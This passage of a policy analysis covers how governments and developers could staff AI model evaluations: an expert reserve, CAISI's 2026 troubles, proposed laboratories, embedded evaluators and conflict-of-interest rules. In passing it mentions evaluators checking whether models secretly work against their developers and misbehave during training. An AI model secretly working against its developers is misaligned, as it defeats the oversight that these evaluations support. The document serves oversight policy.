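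In a crisis, or when an agency asked for help, the office would call up members in consultation with White House bodies such as the National Security Council. Members would serve as special government employees, a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. Conflict-of-interest rules are somewhat looser for them than for regular staff. They can also draw their usual salary alongside government pay, which other federal employees generally can't do. The government would pay members normal federal rates or a capped stipend, and would encourage their employers to make up the difference. Like military reservists, members would have some legal protection for their jobs.

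O'Brien and colleagues prefer that Congress create the corps by law, because only Congress can allow higher pay. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, could act sooner by adding a reserve to the Schedule A exceptions. The president has since told OPM to start one.

### The reserve ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until early October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The director must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs, among others. The reserve is to consist of "non-governmental AI talent" that supports federal work on AI national security issues as needed.

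That paragraph is all the memorandum contains on the reserve. It doesn't specify how many members the reserve will have, who qualifies, what they will earn, how they will train or who may call them up. It provides no money, and everything in it depends on the funds Congress makes available. OPM could meet the deadline just by starting to plan. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no public announcement that the reserve has members.

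The memorandum's reserve has a broader purpose than O'Brien and colleagues' corps, since "AI national security issues" could include testing a model as well as responding to an attack. But most of the memorandum is about helping the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI quickly, and the reserve appears in a section on building capacity for adoption. OPM could therefore follow the president's instructions by filling the reserve with engineers who install AI systems. An evaluation body that wanted biologists from the reserve would need OPM to include them in the entry rules.

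The idea has support from groups with quite different politics. In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposed a part-time "Tech Force Reserve" of technical experts who would keep their private-sector careers. The institute says the government has trouble competing with industry because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make people sell their investments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *America's military is racing to integrate AI* that the memorandum is an implicit admission that the government can't permanently hire the AI experts it would need in a crisis.

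The reserve may also have a troubled predecessor. A Washington Examiner headline reads, "Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?" This may refer to the digital corps favoured by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, said in remarks published by WestExec Advisors that members would serve 38 days a year for five years and help agencies work out how best to use AI. That is about as much time as a part-time military reservist spends in training. The 2026 memorandum doesn't specify how much of a member's time employers would lose, as the digital corps plan did.

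The administration has made more visible progress with Tech Force, a programme of two-year government jobs for technologists. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that it had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November. That is half the 1,000 people expected, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*, but well above earlier efforts. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* says that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year and that the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort.

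Tech Force shows that the government can recruit hundreds of technologists in under a year when a central programme screens the candidates, although it isn't a reserve, because its members leave their old jobs. Money may be harder to find than applicants. FedScoop reports that the Energy Department wanted ten developers but, because of budget constraints, sought only a data scientist and a software engineer. It received more than 275 applications for those two posts. Companies including OpenAI may nominate their own employees for Tech Force. That is reasonable for modernising a department's software, but a reserve that tests models would need to choose people differently.

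### Using a reserve for routine testing

O'Brien and colleagues planned only for people who respond to incidents already under way, and left prevention to other research. Testing a model before release is prevention, so an evaluation body couldn't adopt their design unchanged.

The most obvious difference is in who should serve. The engineers who built a model may be the most useful people to call when it has escaped their company's control, but they are the least suitable people to test it independently. O'Brien and colleagues find the highest concentration of AI security experts in private companies, so a testing reserve loses much of the pool that their reserve depends on. The loss is probably smaller in biology and chemistry, where universities and public laboratories employ many of the specialists. O'Brien and colleagues consider the IPA's exclusion of for-profit companies its biggest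 drawback, but it could be useful for a testing reserve because it automatically keeps out people employed by most developers.

Pay would also have to work differently. O'Brien and colleagues want employers to top up reservists' government pay. If the employer is an AI developer, it would be paying someone to judge its own model or a competitor's. For testing, the government would do better to cover the full cost or accept top-ups only from employers with no stake in the result.

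The legal limits on temporary work also matter more for a reserve. CAISSI's own staff test models, so its lawyers might object if a reservist on an expert appointment did the same. Appointing a virologist to write a marking scheme that no CAISSI employee could write would be easier to justify than appointing an engineer to run standard tests. The critical-need exception in Schedule A allows both kinds of work, but only for 60 days in any 12 months. Another Schedule A exception covers scientific experts who work intermittently, and they can stay indefinitely if they work less than half-time. It looks like the best fit, although it describes their work as "consultation", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers hands-on testing.

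The 130-day limit for special government employees would seldom cause trouble, and a member's employer would probably object long before she reached it. Answering a 200-question test for a human baseline would take her roughly six to thirteen working days, so she could take ten such tests a year. A scientist who supervised all 39 sessions of the Active Site trial would use less than a third of her 130 days, though the 60-day rule would prevent her from supervising a second trial in the same year.

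Evaluators can often plan ahead for routine testing, which is harder to do for a crisis. If developers told the testing centre roughly when they planned to release a model, the centre could run a rota. Members would offer weeks in advance, perhaps two or three a year, and the centre would try to have a virologist, a chemist and a security specialist on call each month. University scientists could choose weeks when they don't teach. A rota needs no emergency powers, and employers could plan around it. The rota would fail if a developer brought a release forward, so the centre would still need a few people willing to come at short notice.

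The best host for the reserve also changes when its purpose is testing rather than crisis response. O'Brien and colleagues had good reason to worry about CAISSI's size and inexperience in a crisis, but CAISSI is the strongest candidate for testing because it knows which experts a particular test needs and would see the quality of their work. It would need more staff to schedule reservists and to have secure computers and trained supervisors ready when they arrive, or they will waste their first week.

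Scott Kupor, OPM's director and vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that the task force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested independent auditors who would report to company boards, with the government able to check compliance. Officials who check an auditor's findings on biological risk will need a biologist's help, and Kupor is well placed to connect the reserve to this work because his office has to set it up.

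### Whether members would come when called

A reserve with many members may still have few available when a test is due. Some will be ill, travelling or in the middle of an experiment, and others will have a conflict of interest with the developer. Suppose a test needs three virologists and each one in the reserve has an even chance of being free. If the reserve had only three, all of them would be free only one time in eight. To have at least a 90% chance of finding three, it would need nine. If each had only a one-in-three chance of being free, it would need 15. Covering six specialities to that standard would take between 54 and 90 people, which is as many as the EU's whole panel or more.

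Even those figures are optimistic, because they assume that members' absences are independent, and in a crisis they often won't be. After an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen, the government would need virologists at the same time as their own hospitals and laboratories did. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this problem. An employer that lends someone under the IPA can end the arrangement at any time, and OPM only advises 30 days' notice. One expert told them that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times with plenty of warning. O'Brien and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a university letting a large share of its AI faculty go at once. A reserve should therefore recruit from many employers and avoid taking several specialists in the same field from one laboratory.

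Employers' lawyers may hold people back too. Federal law permanently bars former special government employees from representing anyone before the government on a matter they worked on substantially while in service. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reads this broadly and tells its staff they can't work on the same matter at all when they return. A biosecurity researcher who helped the government test a model might have to give up a related project at her university. OPM and the Office of Government Ethics could ease this concern by publishing guidance on which kinds of testing count as the same matter.

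O'Brien and colleagues suggest encouraging employers to release staff through measures such as tax incentives, modest payments and public recognition. Job protection would stop an employer from dismissing a reservist, but her laboratory would still be short-staffed while she is away. Money for a temporary replacement would probably help a small research group more than recognition. Nobody has yet tried these measures with a reserve of AI evaluators, so their effect is unknown.

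Experience with part-time appointments is more encouraging. Between 2005 and 2014, federal agencies had an average of about 2,000 special government employees a year, not counting those on federal boards, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by O'Brien and colleagues. Agencies therefore know how to employ people for part of the year. But the figures count people who had accepted appointments, so they can't show how many would have come within a week of an unexpected call.

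MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reports that about 11,000 technologists have expressed interest in serving through the Tech Talent Project, which tries to bring them into federal and state government. The project's director, Jennifer Anastasoff, warned that candidates may take other jobs while they wait for agencies to finish hiring and security checks. A reserve would suffer less from these delays than ordinary recruitment does, because a virologist who intends to keep her current job can easily wait six months to join a list. However, people who express interest have not committed to serve, and even thousands of willing software engineers can't fill a gap in another specialty, such as radiochemistry.

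Members who do come may be out of practice. A virologist will have kept up her virology, but she may have forgotten how to log in to the secure system, what she is allowed to write down and how to get a useful answer from a model. Two exercises a year would help. Regular testing would probably help more, since members would use the same equipment and work with the same staff as in an emergency. This is a good reason to use one reserve for both regular testing and emergencies, with developers' employees on a separate list for crises only.

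The cheapest way to test a reserve is to call its members. A few times a year, the programme office could contact a random sample without warning and ask who could start within 48 hours and who within two weeks. It could publish the results by speciality, without names. If only one chemist in five could come, the office would know to recruit more chemists or pay a few a retainer.

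## The case for permanent institutions instead of a pool

An expert called up from a pool has to join a team that already has the model, a secure computer and a partly written test. Some people conclude that public money should go to that team first, because a list of experts is easier to put together. They propose either a team of government staff or one at an independent organisation that a public body has approved.

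### Why evaluators work in teams

Much of the skill in an evaluation has little to do with virology or chemistry. Reflection AI's stray dollar sign, and the refusals that looked like ignorance in the study by Zhang and colleagues, are faults that a team checks for every time once it has found them. AI agents have made this skill harder to acquire. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, says in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that an evaluator who only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Somebody has to read the whole record of its steps. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents together, adds new sources of variation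 to the result. A virologist who comes for two weeks a year has little chance to learn how to deal with them.

Testing also has to continue as models change. Patricia Paskov, whose proposed EU taskforce would have kept evaluation standards up to date, told NPR that a model goes through tests, fixes and further tests before its developer decides whether to release it. Results are more useful when evaluators repeat the same test on successive models. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that houses CAISI, plots American and Chinese models on one scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. UK AISI ran its cyber tests on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, reported the results alongside those of similar tests from 2025, and planned to test a third, Kimi K3, on the same basis. If new specialists designed the test each time, it would be hard to tell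 whether a change in results came from the models or the test.

Equipment would be the hardest thing for a pool to supply. Some evaluations require a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Whoever holds the weights becomes a target for thieves, including foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for such evaluations, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one version of Llama. However, they would need to be in a facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand an attack by a hostile state. The memo also cites a security consultancy's view that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is that secure. Such a facility would need an owner and year-round staff.

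These arguments are strong for engineering and cybersecurity, where an evaluator has work every week. They are weaker for the rare specialities that suit a reserve, such as aerosol physics, because even with a good team and good equipment, a specialist wouldn't have enough work to fill a year.

### UK AISI and CAISSI compared

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, do similar jobs, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. CAISI's problem is resources rather than the quality of its staff, who include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer says many consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

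Neither centre has regulatory powers, so both depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it new models before release.

The two centres differ more in what the public learns from them. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. This is a rough measure, because developers choose what to include and CAISSI may have reported problems privately. The difference suggests that a larger staff produces more findings, but the effect of staffing is hard to separate from that of the restrictions on CAISSI's public work.

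UK AISI also has close ties to senior government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has, including through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI still publishes test results, so a testing body can be close to a head of government and report publicly.

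### CAISSI in 2026

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House had him removed four days later. The Washington Post reported that this happened after officials realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration (cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July. A department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

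The administration could have set a rule to keep recent employees of any developer from running the agency that tests its models, and there is a reasonable argument for one. It announced no such rule, and some officials attributed the removal to the feud with Anthropic.

The centre's public work then shrank. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* found that the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared within a week. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report from June, says that White House officials had it removed while they finished an executive order on AI security. After the president signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the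 order into effect, though testing continued internally.

The same report describes a struggle over who should judge models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISSI already did. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power, though its support was slightly awkward because CAISSI tests OpenAI's models.

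NIST still published assessments of two Chinese models. It released one of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and later one of Kimi K3, which measured how far the model got through each stage of building a working cyberattack. If CAISI can publish only on foreign models, Americans will learn less about the models they use most than about foreign ones. A detailed account of what a model can attack may help criminals, so officials have a fair reason for caution. But they could delay or redact the details and still publish that a test took place and what it broadly found.

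CAISSI also had little influence on decisions. In June the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for nearly three weeks on national-security grounds. CAISSI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department took part, but CAISSI was not among the participants named, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

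In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the centre's findings could now be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because an accurate assessment doesn't protect anyone if the people in charge don't read it. In June, CAISSI had its own place in the Commerce Department, and the people who decided on Mythos and Fable largely ignored it.

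The British example only partly supports this reply. Leung's role as an adviser is public, and UK AISI continues to publish, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers do. They cannot make that comparison when the reporting line is informal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents on its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement the two reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

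A publicly controlled evaluator therefore doesn't depend on developers' money but is still exposed to political pressure. A pool run by the same department would be equally exposed, because an official who can stop CAISSI's reports can also stop a report that three reservists wrote. Legal protection probably matters more than whether the staff are permanent. Members of the EU's scientific panel, for example, have a legal duty to refuse instructions, and a law could give CAISSI's staff the same duty.

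A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISSI's existing role into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to a different department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but to protect its findings, Congress would also need to limit the grounds for dismissing a director and set a timetable for publishing assessments.

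### A national laboratory and an enlarged centre

The Federation of American Scientists has published two plans for a larger American institution. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes the more independent one, a laboratory set up as a federally funded research and development centre, which the government pays for and an outside organisation manages. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on these terms.

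The laboratory could hire faster and pay more than CAISSI because its researchers would not be civil servants. The Federation of American Scientists also expects that the freedom to publish would attract people from companies that keep their research secret. The Commerce Department could either begin with a prototype of a few dozen researchers and support staff or build the full laboratory at once. The memo compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, and the proposal allows two years.

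An outside manager would partly insulate the researchers from the government. The memo quotes experts who say that the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should find out and let it decide how. A White House official could not remove a researcher as easily as they could remove a CAISSI director. But the laboratory would still need money from Congress and a renewed contract. The memo acknowledges that the Energy Department's closer oversight of its own laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement.

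The laboratory's purpose is a bigger worry. The Federation of American Scientists presents it as a way to serve the administration's agenda, and assigns it both export promotion and security testing. If the laboratory found that a leading American model was dangerous, the finding would hurt the exports it was supposed to promote. Its scientists might publish the finding anyway, but making them the country's only judges of such models would be unwise.

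The other plan would keep the work inside government. It would enlarge CAISSI into a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff and separate divisions for evaluation, emergency response and research. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior officials.

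This is the strongest argument for closeness to government. The director would have a defined right of access to the president, and the centre would report to Congress every year. Government auditors would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would examine the quality of its science. These arrangements would not guarantee honest reports, but they would leave more of a record than an informal request to staff.

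The plan also deals sensibly with the shortage of secure equipment. According to the memo, without a secure facility the centre could not safely hold model weights, which would severely limit its testing. The centre would borrow classified computers from Energy Department laboratories in its first six months and start building its own facility after about a year. The Federation of American Scientists aimed for full capacity by early 2027, which now looks unachievable because CAISSI spent the second half of 2026 without a permanent director.

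The two institutions could coexist. Before a department can create a federally funded centre, it must show it has enough expertise to judge the centre's work. The laboratory proposal therefore has an expanded CAISI oversee the laboratory. If the Commerce Department lets CAISI decline, it will find it harder to create a laboratory to replace it.

Both plans are vague about domain experts. The laboratory's budget covers AI researchers, software developers, policy experts, administrators and computing staff. The enlarged centre would have a security group to assess whether models could help make weapons, but the memo doesn't specify how many of its members would be biologists or chemists. A centre with 150 technical staff could employ several of them full time. It would still have to borrow experts in narrower subjects, so even this plan would need some kind of pool.

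### Independent organisations on an approved list

An alternative is to fund several evaluation organisations outside government and have a public body decide which are good enough. No single minister could then silence all of them, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss a result that two competing organisations had reached separately. The organisations would keep their own staff, equipment and methods between tests.

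The AI Office is working on part of such a scheme. At an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, it proposed a way to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator should have domain expertise and evaluation skills, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but asked for clarifications. They also suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The European Commission published a report on 21 October, which the Office describes as its current view and says may change.

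According to the European Commission's workshop invitation, *Call for participants* (2026), the scheme's requirements are for organisations that developers engage under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They don't apply to the scientific panel or to experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. The developer would still choose and usually pay the evaluator. A minimum score could rule out an incompetent or captive organisation, but the developer could still pick whichever approved evaluator had been most lenient with other companies. Having the AI Office assign evaluators would solve this problem, but the Office would then be responsible for scheduling.

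A single score could also hide gaps in expertise. An organisation with excellent security engineers and no biologist might earn a high total and then agree to run a pathogen test. Separate scores for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other fields would prevent this and show the AI Office where Europe lacks evaluators. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office issued its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, asking developers about their current practices, including independent external evaluations.

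American bills have covered different parts of a system for auditing and certifying AI. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 provided for the state to approve private bodies that certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo an audit. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, developers of the most advanced models would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

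A list of approved evaluators and a duty to hire an evaluator are more useful together. Approved evaluators may have no clients if developers have no duty to hire one, and developers can meet a duty by choosing the most lenient evaluator if there is no list. The quality of the list matters even more when certified models get legal protection, because companies then have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and certifiers have a reason to be lenient.

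Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed a more cooperative arrangement in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023). They thought that evaluators lacked variety, effort was misdirected and incentives were poor. In their consortium, developers and outside evaluators from several countries would coordinate the work. This could suit scarce domain experts well, because a radiochemist could contribute to one test that every member used instead of repeating the work for each. The drawback is that the companies being tested would belong to the body that organises the tests. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called for an oversight body that is both independent and led by the industry, which has the same problem. Developers could reasonably supply models and technical advice to a consortium, but they should have no vote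 on who tests their models or what the testers publish.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, which is called embedded evaluation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Being on a public list doesn't by itself give evaluators that access. In the White House accord later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a looser commitment that doesn't require anyone to work inside a company.

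An embedded evaluator can see decisions that a finished report leaves out. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a developer decides what "safe" means, which result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, so that regulators can see them without dictating them. An evaluator who was on site when a developer ended a biological test could explain why.

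Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture may do careful work, but an unwelcome finding could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as the assessment fee.

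Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, is much stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on TechCrunch, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't withdraw its regulator's right to inspect.

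OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Some of the main arrangements at the two companies are:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Its own assessments; Anthropic can request removal only of certain kinds of information |
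| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Results, with Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds |

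METR has a narrower task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. It can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

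thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them has the task of checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said that the terms make it easy to hide information. Their dismissal gives them a reason for resentment, but they had seen the company's dealings with outside evaluators at close range.

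For biological and chemical risks, the more serious gap is in which evaluators have access. All four assessments at OpenAI concern the behaviour of models or the methods for studying it. SecureBio, the only biology specialist in the table, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Checking a biology report for dangerous details before publication is reasonable, but a veto over the whole report goes much further. A developer that trusts METR to publish with limited redactions could offer SecureBio similar terms.

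European officials are considering rules for such arrangements. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop in January 2027 on how to grade embedded evaluators, what they should see, how long they should stay and when a developer may delay publication. The AI Office also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and of rotating individual staff. Rotation would limit friendships between evaluators and the people they assess, but the team would lose some of the experience that makes a permanent team valuable. An organisation could reduce the loss by replacing one or two people at a time.

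Developers can still end or narrow these voluntary arrangements. Embedded evaluators might have a public employer if the EU placed safety teams inside AI laboratories, as Hungary has suggested. Legislation could give them a right to stay.

### A permanent core that borrows specialists

The arguments for institutions and for pools mostly concern different people. Engineers who run tests every week should work together permanently at an institution that owns its computers, while specialists needed for a few days a year should keep their ordinary jobs. A sensible hybrid would have a permanent core of perhaps 50 to 100 people who maintain the tests, run the models and publish results. They would call on outside specialists to check a threat model, write tasks or interpret a surprising score.

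The core would need a few scientists. A full-time biologist could not replace a virologist, an immunologist and an aerosol physicist, but she would know which of them a test required, prepare the work before they arrived, and could recognise a weak answer from any of them. The same arrangement could work at an independent organisation, as long as the public body funding it did not let a developer choose the specialists.

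Facilities can be borrowed too. The enlarged American centre would start by using the Energy Department's classified computers, and a smaller country could pay for time at UK AISI or a national laboratory. The owner would have to give visiting evaluators firm dates, because a developer may release its model before the owner's projects are finished.

In 2026, NIST began another kind of hybrid, a programme in which outside experts contribute test data that developers don't see. If developers had the questions, they could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then be weak evidence of what a model can do. The approach also saves experts' time, since NIST's staff can run a chemist's questions on every new model without calling her back.

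Withheld data can't fully replace specialists. Questions become too easy as models improve, and a developer may see them when an evaluator sends them to a model on the company's servers. Running the model on NIST's machines would avoid this, but that requires the weights and the secure facility that CAISI lacks. The programme will also work best for questions with a settled answer. If a model proposes a laboratory method that none of the contributors had thought of, NIST will need to find a chemist who can judge it that week.

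## Can enough experts be free of developer ties?

A chemist whom NIST finds on short notice may already be advising the company whose model she will evaluate. A pool can check for such ties in advance, but it will lose some members by doing so, because many people who know how to test AI models learned by working for developers. How many remain depends on which ties the pool counts and what it does about them.

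A conflict of interest is an interest that may compromise an expert's independence, or may reasonably be seen to. An honest expert can therefore have one, and it can lead her to favor a developer without realizing it. When many of the answers she grades are borderline, slight leniency is enough to change the score.

### How a tie could bias a judgement

Employment is the clearest tie. An employee relies on the developer for her salary and promotion, and a bad result could delay a model that her colleagues have spent a year on. A consultant relies on the developer less, but she may want it to hire her again. Either could also be too hard on a competitor's model, which is easy to miss when people are looking for leniency.

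People who leave a developer can keep their equity, meaning shares or rights to receive them. Suppose a former engineer still holds $500,000 of a developer's stock. If her report delays a release and the stock falls 10%, she loses $50,000, probably far more than she would earn from a few weeks of testing.

Research grants and free model access can tie experts to developers they have never worked for. A professor may need a company's grant to keep paying her doctoral students. Another may have built her research on free access to a model without its safeguards, which the company can withdraw. No money changes hands in the second case, so a list of payments would miss it.

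An expert can also feel pressure from her employer's contracts with developers, even if she has no part in them. A contract that provides half the income of a 20-person evaluation organisation matters more than the same contract would at a large university. Her family's interests can create similar pressure. If her husband owns shares in a developer, her report could affect their value.

The hope of a future job with a developer is the hardest tie to detect, because it leaves no record. Which way it would bias an expert is also hard to predict. An expert who wants to join a developer might avoid annoying it, or might try to impress its safety team by finding every fault they can.

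### Four rules for dealing with ties

The simplest rule excludes anyone with a particular tie from the pool. This works well for employment, which is easy to check, but it also excludes useful experts with narrower ties. A chemist who consults for one developer could still judge the models of companies she has no ties to, although she might have a reason to be hard on that developer's direct competitors.

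With recusal, an expert who has a developer as a client stays in the pool and steps aside only from tasks that involve that client. This works only if whoever assigns the task knows about the tie beforehand and can find a replacement. Recusal works less well for general standards. A new method for testing chemical knowledge affects every developer, so a chemist tied to any of them would have to step aside from some of the pool's most important work.

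A rule that only requires disclosure excludes no experts and leaves readers to judge their ties. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires outside experts to declare their interests and publishes the declarations, though it also has a policy for preventing conflicts. *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024), by the campaign group Testbiotech, examined the agency's new panel on genetically modified organisms. According to GMWatch, another campaign site, almost half of the 16 members were involved in developing genetically modified plants, and five had applied for patents, often together with companies. Publishing the declarations let outsiders count these ties but didn't remove them. The count probably overstates the problem, since a scientist can develop such a plant without any link to a seed company.

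A waiting period requires a gap between working for a developer and working for the pool. A gap before service gives old loyalties time to fade, though it doesn't address shares the expert still holds in the developer. A gap afterwards makes it harder for a developer to reward a friendly expert with a job. But a virologist who serves ten days a year might reasonably refuse to join if she then couldn't work for any developer for 12 months. A ban limited to the companies whose models she tested would be easier to accept.

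### What the EU panel's rule covers

The EU's scientific panel combines exclusion, recusal and disclosure. Article 10 of the European Commission's implementing regulation bars members, throughout their term, from employment or contracts with an AI provider "which could affect" their independence, impartiality and objectivity. The Commission's call for applicants omits that qualifier and applies the ban from the time of application.

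Read literally, the Commission's call would exclude much of the field, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a developer. The ban also covers providers of any AI system, a much larger group than the makers of general-purpose models. A university that releases its own diagnostic software may count as a provider, and most panel members work in academia. The Commission presumably considers whether each contract could affect someone's judgement, which is sensible but leaves officials a lot of discretion.

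Applicants must also complete a declaration form, which covers more ties than the ban does.

| Tie | Does Article 10 bar it? | Must an applicant declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment by a developer | Yes, during the term | Yes, for the past five years |
| Consulting | Yes, during the term, if it could affect independence | Yes, for the past five years |
| Equity | Not by itself | Yes, if she now holds more than €10,000 in one company or 5% of its votes |
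| Research grant | Only if it involves a contract that could affect independence | Yes, for the past five years, including grants to her institution |
| Free model access | Only if it involves a contract that could affect independence | Probably, as non-monetary research support |
| Employer's contracts | No | Research support, yes; ordinary fees, unclear |
| Family interests | No | Yes, if they could seem to undermine her independence |
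| Hope of a future job | No | No, but she must report changes, including upcoming activities |

The form has a catch-all question for anything else that could seem to undermine an applicant's independence, so a careful applicant would disclose some of what the other questions miss. The rule itself also has gaps. Someone could leave a developer the day before applying, keep a large shareholding and still satisfy the ban on employment and contracts. She could also return to the developer the day after her term ended, because Article 10 has no waiting period. Close family means her spouse or registered partner, children and parents, so an unregistered partner who works for a developer would come up only under the catch-all question.

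An expert who declares an interest can still be appointed. Commission officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint her with restrictions, such as barring her from drafting or voting on an opinion. The Commission considers conflicts again whenever it assigns a task, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who doesn't keep her declaration up to date. The declarations are public, but the Commission signals to search engines not to list them, so a search for a member's name may not turn up her declaration.

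Recusal makes it harder for the panel to issue alerts about dangerous models. If 12 of the 60 members had to abstain because of ties to the developer, the required 31 votes would have to come from the other 48, or about 65% of them. Each abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against the alert. A developer that funded research at many universities could be better protected by a rule meant to limit its influence.

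### A panel member from an evaluation organisation

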